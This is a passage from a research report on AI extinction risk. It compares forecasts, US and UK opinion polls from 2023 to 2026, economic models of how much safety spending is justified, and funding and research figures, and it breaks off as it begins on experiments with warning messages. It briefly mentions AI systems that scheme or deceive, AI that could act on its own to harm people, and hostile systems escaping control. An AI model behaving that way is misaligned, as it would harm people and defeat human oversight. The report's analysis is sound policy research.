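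Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than experts. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, scored recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Experts were also too cautious. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. Todd notes that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

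These errors are a reason to give superforecasters less weight on how fast AI will advance. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be, since a person can underestimate a technology and still be right that people will keep it under control. But the panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so anyone who accepts that faster progress means more risk, and has been surprised by the speed of progress, should probably raise their estimate.

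Other forecasters with good short-term records give higher figures. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9 percent around the time of the tournament, five times the superforecasters' median. More recently, AI models have probably matched superforecasters on FRI's test of short-term forecasting, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September 2026, FRI asked four leading models how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median answer was 12.3 percent, more than twice the human experts' median.

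A good short-term record therefore does not by itself lead to a low estimate. The models' figure is not independent evidence of danger either, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), considers it an open question how much the models' skill declines on other kinds of questions, and the same question is open for human forecasters.

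Waiting will not settle the matter soon. For 2030, the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02 percent and superforecasters at 0.0001 percent. Suppose an observer gives each group an even chance of having the right numbers. If humanity is still here at the end of 2030, the observer's confidence in the experts should become:

0.9998 ÷ (0.9998 + 0.999999) ≈ 0.49995

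That is practically no change. Based on the two groups' forecasts for 2050, it would have fallen only to 49.7 percent by then. The questions about AI capabilities that resolve in 2030 will be more informative, but the first set of results showed no link between accuracy and estimates of the risk.

A government has to decide before then, and it can combine the two estimates according to how much it trusts each group. If it gave superforecasters nine times as much weight as AI experts, it would still arrive at a figure well above the superforecasters' own:

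0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3% ≈ 0.64%

Even 0.38 percent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and superforecasters did not treat the risk as negligible. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats, superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI deserved less than nuclear war in total but was more neglected. However, all this money was reserved for preventing disasters, so their answers don't show how much they would take from schools or hospitals to prevent them.

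## Opinion polls of the public, 2023 to 2026

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about whether the chance of extinction from AI is closer to 0.4 or 3 percent. Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability. They ask whether people are concerned about extinction or think it is likely, and since 2023 the share of Americans who say so has ranged from 27 to 73 percent. Much of that range comes from how the questions are worded. To estimate how many voters would support action, a politician also needs to know how many of these answers reflect a firm opinion.

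### Three years of the same question

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov has repeated the question several times, which makes it the best guide to whether opinion has changed.

That November, YouGov (2023) found 43 percent concerned. The share was down to 36 percent at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June, and YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll that ended on 2 April, found 45 percent. Concern was roughly the same as it had been three years earlier, after rapid progress in AI. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the recent polls have margins of error of about four points, but the fall in 2024 was too large to be chance.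 YouGov ran its first poll just after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development, so the news may have temporarily raised concern.

Liberals have become more concerned than conservatives, which the total does not show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. The political divide seems to be recent, since Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in October 2025. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

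Liberals may have learned more about the danger, or they may be reacting against President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about extinction. The polls don't show which explanation is right. If liberals are reacting against Trump, their concern could fall again under a president they support.

### The main polls compared

Many organisations polled Americans in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were publicly calling for slower development. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 percent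 saw a very small risk or none.

Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The highest figure came at the end of the month in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

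Three other polls give context for these results. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the growing use of AI in daily life without mentioning any danger. The magazine The Argument asked registered voters about extinction, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

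| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Likelihood that AI will end the human race | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 59% agree |
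| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
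| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News, September 2026 | US adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | A majority worried |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

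### How wording changes the total

Even polls that ask about likelihood disagree. Yahoo's figure of 53 percent is almost twice The Argument's 27 percent, although the polls were only seven months apart and concern in YouGov's series was, if anything, rising. The samples may explain part of the difference. Registered voters are older than adults in general, and in April 2023 YouGov found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. But age is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap, so the wording of the questions probably matters too.

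Polls that ask about risk produce higher figures than polls that ask about likelihood. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity might well call that a moderate risk, but would not call the event likely. Politico's 63 percent and The Argument's 27 percent are therefore compatible. Only 37 percent of Politico's respondents rated the risk higher than "moderate".

Concern is vaguer still, and Quinnipiac's 73 percent is far above the 45 percent that YouGov found six months earlier. One reason is that 18 percent of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Leaving these people out reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20:

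YouGov: 45 ÷ (100 − 18) ≈ 55%

Quinnipiac: 73 ÷ (100 − 2) ≈ 74%

The questions also differed. YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about future AI that *could* threaten human survival, which is easier to believe. The warnings in September may explain the rest of the difference in results, but measuring their effect would require asking the same question before and after them.

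YouGov tested some of these effects. In its first poll, it asked about AI becoming more intelligent than people and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. After criticism online, it ran a second poll a few days later without this introduction. The second poll began with human extinction in general and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, which 10 percent did. Again, 46 percent were concerned, so the earlier questions had not created the concern.

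Naming a particular danger did seem to raise concern. YouGov found that 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race when the question gave no cause, but 66 percent were concerned when it named nuclear weapons as the cause. At least 23 percent must therefore have been concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but not about extinction in general. YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, which probably also raised the estimates AI Impacts' respondents gave for loss of control.

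A later YouGov poll had a similar result, with 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies, yet YouGov has found more people worried about each when it asked about them by name. Respondents apparently don't think through the possible causes before they answer.

### What people name without prompting

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without suggested answers, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, they estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent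 and pandemics with 37 percent. The estimate for asteroids and other cosmic events was 25 percent.

When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to choose up to three causes from a list, 17 percent chose robots or AI. The list nearly doubled the figure for AI compared with Rethink Priorities' open question, but it did not raise the figure for climate change, which 38 percent chose from the list and 58 percent wrote down unprompted. Rethink Priorities noted that most of its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two each. The extra answers should have made AI come up more often in the open question, but it came up about half as often.

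The researchers suggest two explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI until someone mentions it, but then find it plausible. Most concern about it would then be dormant and unlikely to influence how they vote. Or people may already think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, and feel more comfortable choosing it when they see it on a list. In that case, they would be more worried than they admit, and might speak up once others do.

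Americans respond similarly when given a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 percent chose AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction, while 55 percent chose nuclear war. More Republicans than Democrats chose AI (18 to 12 percent), which seems to contradict the finding that liberals worry more about it. However, 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers. Rethink Priorities gives the same explanation for its surprising result that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI. When a question limits the number of answers, the share who choose AI also depends on how people feel about the other options.

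### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In June 2023, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26 percent disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted each comment from the 342 who rejected the statement into one or more categories.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
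|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the statement's comparison with nuclear war rather than dismissing the danger, and some added that AI worried them in other ways. A person could reject the statement for this reason and still support strict regulation. Others thought governments would use AI against their own people long before any machine turned on humanity. The 26 percent who disagreed therefore include some people who are concerned about AI, and the 59 percent who agreed include some who are not very concerned.

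Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43 percent gave other priorities, often climate change, as a reason, compared with 28 percent of the older half. Younger people express more concern about extinction from AI than older people do, but they also have more concerns that compete with it.

More than a fifth of those who disagreed gave the reason that AI was not yet dangerous. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many treated the weakness of AI in 2023 as a sufficient reason not to prepare for stronger systems. This objection is now much weaker, since AI agents complete software projects that would take a skilled person days. If the reasons people gave were their real ones, disagreement should have fallen since 2023. Rethink Priorities warns that the stated reasons may not have been the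 real ones, because people often find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it. The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population, so the percentages are rough.

### Rules and a slower pace

Support for regulation is higher than concern about extinction. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Seventy-three percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 percent of respondents supported the standards without sharing that concern.

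People also want AI regulated for reasons other than extinction risk. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75 percent wanted more regulation and 4 percent wanted less. In the same poll, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45 percent about the replacement of human jobs, but only 18 percent about the end of the human race. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. They quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. He and someone who fears extinction could support the same law, but they might disagree about what to leave out if legislators had to compromise.

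Most Americans would also like AI to develop more slowly, but fewer want it to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48 percent chose a pause while 31 percent chose to continue. Many people who want AI to slow down will probably choose a pause if there is no milder option. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

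The political divide is smaller on this question than on some others. According to Landymore, 58 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause. Trump voters were more evenly split, with 44 percent wanting a pause and 40 percent wanting to continue.

Support for a six-month pause did not depend much on how YouGov described the idea in April 2023. YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it cited the technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it added the critics' reply. However, with about 333 people in each group, the experiment could detect only differences of about seven points or more. In YouGov's first poll, days earlier, 69 percent had supported a pause when asked the version with the leaders' fears.

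None of these questions asked respondents to give anything up. Quinnipiac warned that safety standards might slow AI down, but that would be a further benefit to the 64 percent of the public who already think AI is developing too fast. A better test would be to ask whether people would accept higher taxes, fewer new medicines or a Chinese lead in AI in return for safety. Respondents' priorities give some idea of the answer. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten rated human control as highly important for the government, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. But only 6 percent of the voters polled by The Argument put AI among their two most important issues.

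Most people also distrust the leaders of AI companies, but many think their warnings are sincere. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in these leaders. According to The Express Tribune, about half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

### Outside the United States

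When YouGov first asked Britons in 2016 to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 5 percent chose AI (YouGov, 2023). The figure rose 10 points in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and prominent scientists signed the CAIS statement. In September 2026, YouGov reported a further rise in Britons' worry about AI. Opinion in Britain seems to react to the same events as opinion in America.

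The Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. Some people cite its work as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. YouGov's American polls give only limited support for such a large fall. Concern in those polls dropped from 46 percent in April 2023 to 37 percent in March 2025, but had recovered almost completely a year later. Unless the 67 and 36 percent figures come from the same question asked in the same countries, they are poor evidence that concern halved, because differences in wording or country could explain part of the fall.

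### How many people mean it

Some respondents express concern about whatever a pollster mentions. In April 2023 YouGov asked the same people about nine possible causes of human extinction, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. If none of those people had a real opinion, the share concerned about AI among everyone else would be:

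(46 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 40%

A harsher test uses the 25 percent who were concerned that aliens would end humanity. Some of them may truly fear aliens, but suppose that all of them would have expressed concern about anything. Then the share among the rest would be:

(46 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 28%

Acquiescence could therefore account for much of the total, but not all of it. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes of extinction in 2025, only 2 percent chose an alien invasion and 3 percent a zombie apocalypse, while 16 percent still chose AI. When their choices are limited, people mostly drop the fanciful dangers, and many of those concerned about AI drop it too.

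Other answers suggest that much of the concern is mild. In spring 2026, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 23 percent picked "scared" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, even though they could pick more than one. In March, 80 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI in general (Texas Scorecard, 2026), only slightly more than the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival in September. Perhaps the warnings in between changed many minds, but some respondents may have used the September question to express a general dislike of AI.

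The 17 percent of Politico's respondents who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" are harder to interpret, because a sixth of adults do not behave as though AI will soon kill everyone. The question asked about destruction "eventually", so some may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they disapprove of AI.

People who used AI more, or said they knew more about it, were more likely to be concerned about it ending humanity, so ignorance is not a good explanation for the concern. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, the share was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36 percent overall. Using AI may not be what causes the concern, since young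 people both use AI more and worry more about most kinds of extinction.

Stricter measures taken before September 2026 give fairly similar results. Sixteen percent of Americans chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, 18 percent were very concerned about extinction from AI, and 27 percent of voters called it likely. The harsher correction for acquiescence gives 28 percent. These figures measure different things, but together they suggest that roughly a sixth to a quarter of Americans were fairly seriously concerned about extinction from AI, and that a similar number had a milder concern that depended on the question. In September, 38 percent told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Only asking the same question again over time will show whether that was a lasting change or a reaction to the news, as in 2023.

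## How much is spent on reducing the risk, and how much the estimates would justify

Philanthropists expect to give a little under $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That is a tiny fraction of what companies invest in AI, and most AI researchers told AI Impacts that they wanted society to give safety research more priority. Neither fact shows how much spending would be enough, but economists have a standard method for working out what a reduction in risk is worth. For extinction from AI, its answers range from nothing to a large part of national income, depending on the probability of catastrophe and how far spending can lower it.

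### What a reduction in risk is worth

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

By the same reasoning, a programme against extinction is worth at most the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a life. Cutting a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent is worth:

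(0.01 − 0.005) × $10,000,000 = $50,000 a person

The answer shrinks in proportion if the money achieves less or the risk is smaller.

| What the programme does | Worth per person | Worth to 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Halves a 1% risk | $50,000 | $17 trillion |
| Achieves a tenth as much against a 1% risk | $5,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| Halves a 0.1% risk | $5,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| Achieves a tenth as much against a 0.1% risk | $500 | $170 billion |

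Fifty thousand dollars is more than half of annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But spending it would protect all the years a person has left, and society could spread the cost over ten years, at about 6 percent of GDP a year. Under the most pessimistic assumptions in the table, the cost could be up to $50 a person each year, or $17 billion for the whole country.

These amounts are ceilings. If a programme could halve the risk for $10 a person, there would be no reason to spend $50,000.

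The calculation counts only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the benefits to these people are enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists add the value of all future generations, but that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

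### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount. Covid was also already killing people, which made the danger hard to doubt. Most of the 4 percent was lost business rather than research spending, so by the same standard, the cost of developing AI more slowly would count as spending on safety.

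His model has one typical person, who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction ten years away. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The person gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
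|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1 percent and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount was also zero.

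The high shares conflict with the value-of-life arithmetic in the same paper. In the baseline, Americans would spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 a person, to cut the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth only $33,000 a person. This appears to be because the equation in this March 2025 draft compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

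With the full cost included, Jones's baseline would justify no spending. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which achieve the most, would each buy about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 5 percent, the median in AI Impacts' survey, the first dollars would each buy about two dollars' worth.

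This is not a strong argument against spending, because the baseline is very pessimistic about what money can do. It implies that an extra $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million. Counting only American lives, the money would be well spent if it lowered the chance by at least:

$1 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 3.4 million

Nobody has measured the effect of spending on the risk, and a modest change in the assumed effect turns a bad investment into a good one. Jones's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much to spend, although his model clearly shows which assumptions matter.

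### Accepting risk in return for growth

A society might accept some risk of extinction because AI could make it much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1 percent for illustration.

The best choice depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than that, as most economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction over that time. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they should stop at once in either case.

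In a second version, the risk comes all at once, and AI may also cure diseases. The coefficient in the table measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Coefficient | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life don't become less valuable the way extra cars do. A person who expects AI to double life expectancy to 200 years could therefore believe it has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and still want to build it.

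But even if a high risk would be acceptable, Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous. He treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. The simpler version of his model assumes no economic growth without AI. An online commentary, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, shows that allowing for ordinary growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

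Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that far less risk is acceptable. In their main case, AI takes over the important decisions and raises growth to 30 percent a year. A planner acting for humanity would allow this only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the limit rises to 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent limit also depends on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which puts the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a limit of about 9 percent. The result therefore gives little support for any particular limit, and Growiec and Prettner call this kind of modelling "uncharted territory".

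They also calculate that, even on assumptions that favour taking risks, society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But 87.5 percent is the most that complete safety could be worth in a world growing by 30 percent a year. They do not estimate how much risk a given sum would remove, so their model cannot be used to work out how much to spend.

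### What funders give

The most complete recent list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a nonprofit funding platform last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
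| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The total for 2026 is probably somewhat too high. It counts some money twice, where one funder gives to another, and several of the figures are targets. Macroscopic's figure includes other causes, such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the safety grants it described in June. But the list leaves out private grants and many small donors.

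Funding has grown rapidly, however. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Philanthropic spending on AI safety could grow substantially. The technology news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes, and AI safety would receive only part of that. The value of these assets depends on the value of AI companies, so there would be less money for scrutinising those companies if their shares fell.

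Public spending is harder to add up. The British government gave its AI institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The institute's Alignment Project, a research fund, has over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. In the United States, two government science agencies run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per award for research on understanding and controlling AI. These figures cover different periods and leave out most staff and computing costs, so they don't give a yearly total.

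For comparison, Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024. The philanthropic total expected for 2026 is 0.7 percent of that, and investment has grown since 2024. The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because the investment figure includes company takeovers, while spending on safety research goes largely to salaries.

### Researchers and papers

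*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The true number is probably higher, because a reader pointed out that dozens of organisations were missing. Even twice as many would be far fewer than the 165,000 people who the University College London team found had written AI papers, though many of those people work on AI only part of the time.

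AI safety makes up a much larger share of published research than of spending. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes the last of that year's conferences. The 1 to 3 percent estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite is therefore out of date for these conferences.

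It is unclear how much of this research bears on extinction. The largest category is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, which can also help developers fix ordinary faults. Only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers were about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine were about keeping control of systems that might be hostile. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. If only those papers counted, safety's share would be about 1.3 percent. But that would exclude useful work by other researchers, and the count already leaves out preprints, workshop papers and reports, where much safety research appears.

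A wider definition gives a higher figure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, or 12 percent, were on safety and reliability. Reliability covers many problems that nobody expects to cause extinction.

### What companies disclose

Company safety work is the largest gap in these figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team the following year. Nvidia has committed computing power it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Neither pledge shows what a company spends on safety in a normal year.

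Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, tried to estimate safety's share of the companies' research from their publications. He had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched. More importantly, they noted that companies keep secret most of their research on making their main models more capable, while they are freer to publish safety work. Publications may therefore make safety look like a larger part of the companies' work than it is.

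Ordinary engineering causes the opposite error, because a programmer who stops an AI agent from deleting files, or an engineer who protects a model from theft, may reduce the danger without being counted as safety staff. Companies have commercial reasons to do such work, and its cost could easily exceed all philanthropic funding. But the same work can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful, so its full cost should not count as spending on reducing extinction risk.

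### Whether a gap remains

The standard chosen matters a great deal. One percent of US GDP, which Jones considers justified in most cases, is about $290 billion a year. That is more than all corporate investment in AI in 2024, so the world would not be spending that much on safety even if all company engineering counted as safety work. But this standard comes from a model that seems to understate the cost.

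The most pessimistic row of the value-of-life table gives a limit of $17 billion a year, which is about nine times the philanthropic total for 2026 and about 7 percent of corporate AI investment in 2024. If companies spend that share of their investment on reducing extinction risk, spending reaches the limit.

Deciding whether to spend more does not require a precise probability, so unreliable estimates are a weaker objection than they may seem. The table shows how much of the risk an extra $1 billion would have to remove to be worth spending, counting only American lives.

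| Probability of extinction from AI | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 part in 3,400 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 1 part in 13,000 |
| 3% (AI experts in the 2022 tournament, by 2100) | 1 part in 100,000 |

These thresholds are somewhat too easy to meet for a catastrophe late in the century, since many of today's Americans will have died of other causes by then, but they are also too strict because they leave out everyone in other countries. Even so, a person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should want more spending if another $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that risk.

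A more serious doubt is whether spending more would reduce the risk. The field may lack good researchers more than money, as attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risk thought, and a sudden increase in funding could go to weak projects. One of Finke's readers argued that nothing the companies' safety teams do could prevent extinction.

So a gap remains between what is spent and what would be justified, even for someone who is sceptical about the probability, as long as they think further work would help a little. The gap may disappear for someone who doubts that the work helps at all. But if that person thinks the risk is substantial, they still have no reason to be content with the present course. If money cannot lower the risk, the remaining option is to delay the most dangerous systems or not build them, which would take laws or agreements more than research grants.

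## Experiments on whether extinction warnings move the public to act

Laws that delay or forbid the most dangerous AI systems need political support, and since 2023 many campaigners have tried to win it by warning people that AI could kill everyone. Two studies compared such warnings with messages about other harms from AI, and in both, the extinction warnings did least to make people want to act. The reason is less clear. The danger may feel too remote or too frightening to think about, or people may believe in it but not know what to do about it.

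### A contest between eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, reports one of these tests. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation wrote it with Jai Bhambra of Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it, but they complain that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They propose campaigning on harms closer to people's lives and hope the resulting laws will also protect against catastrophe.

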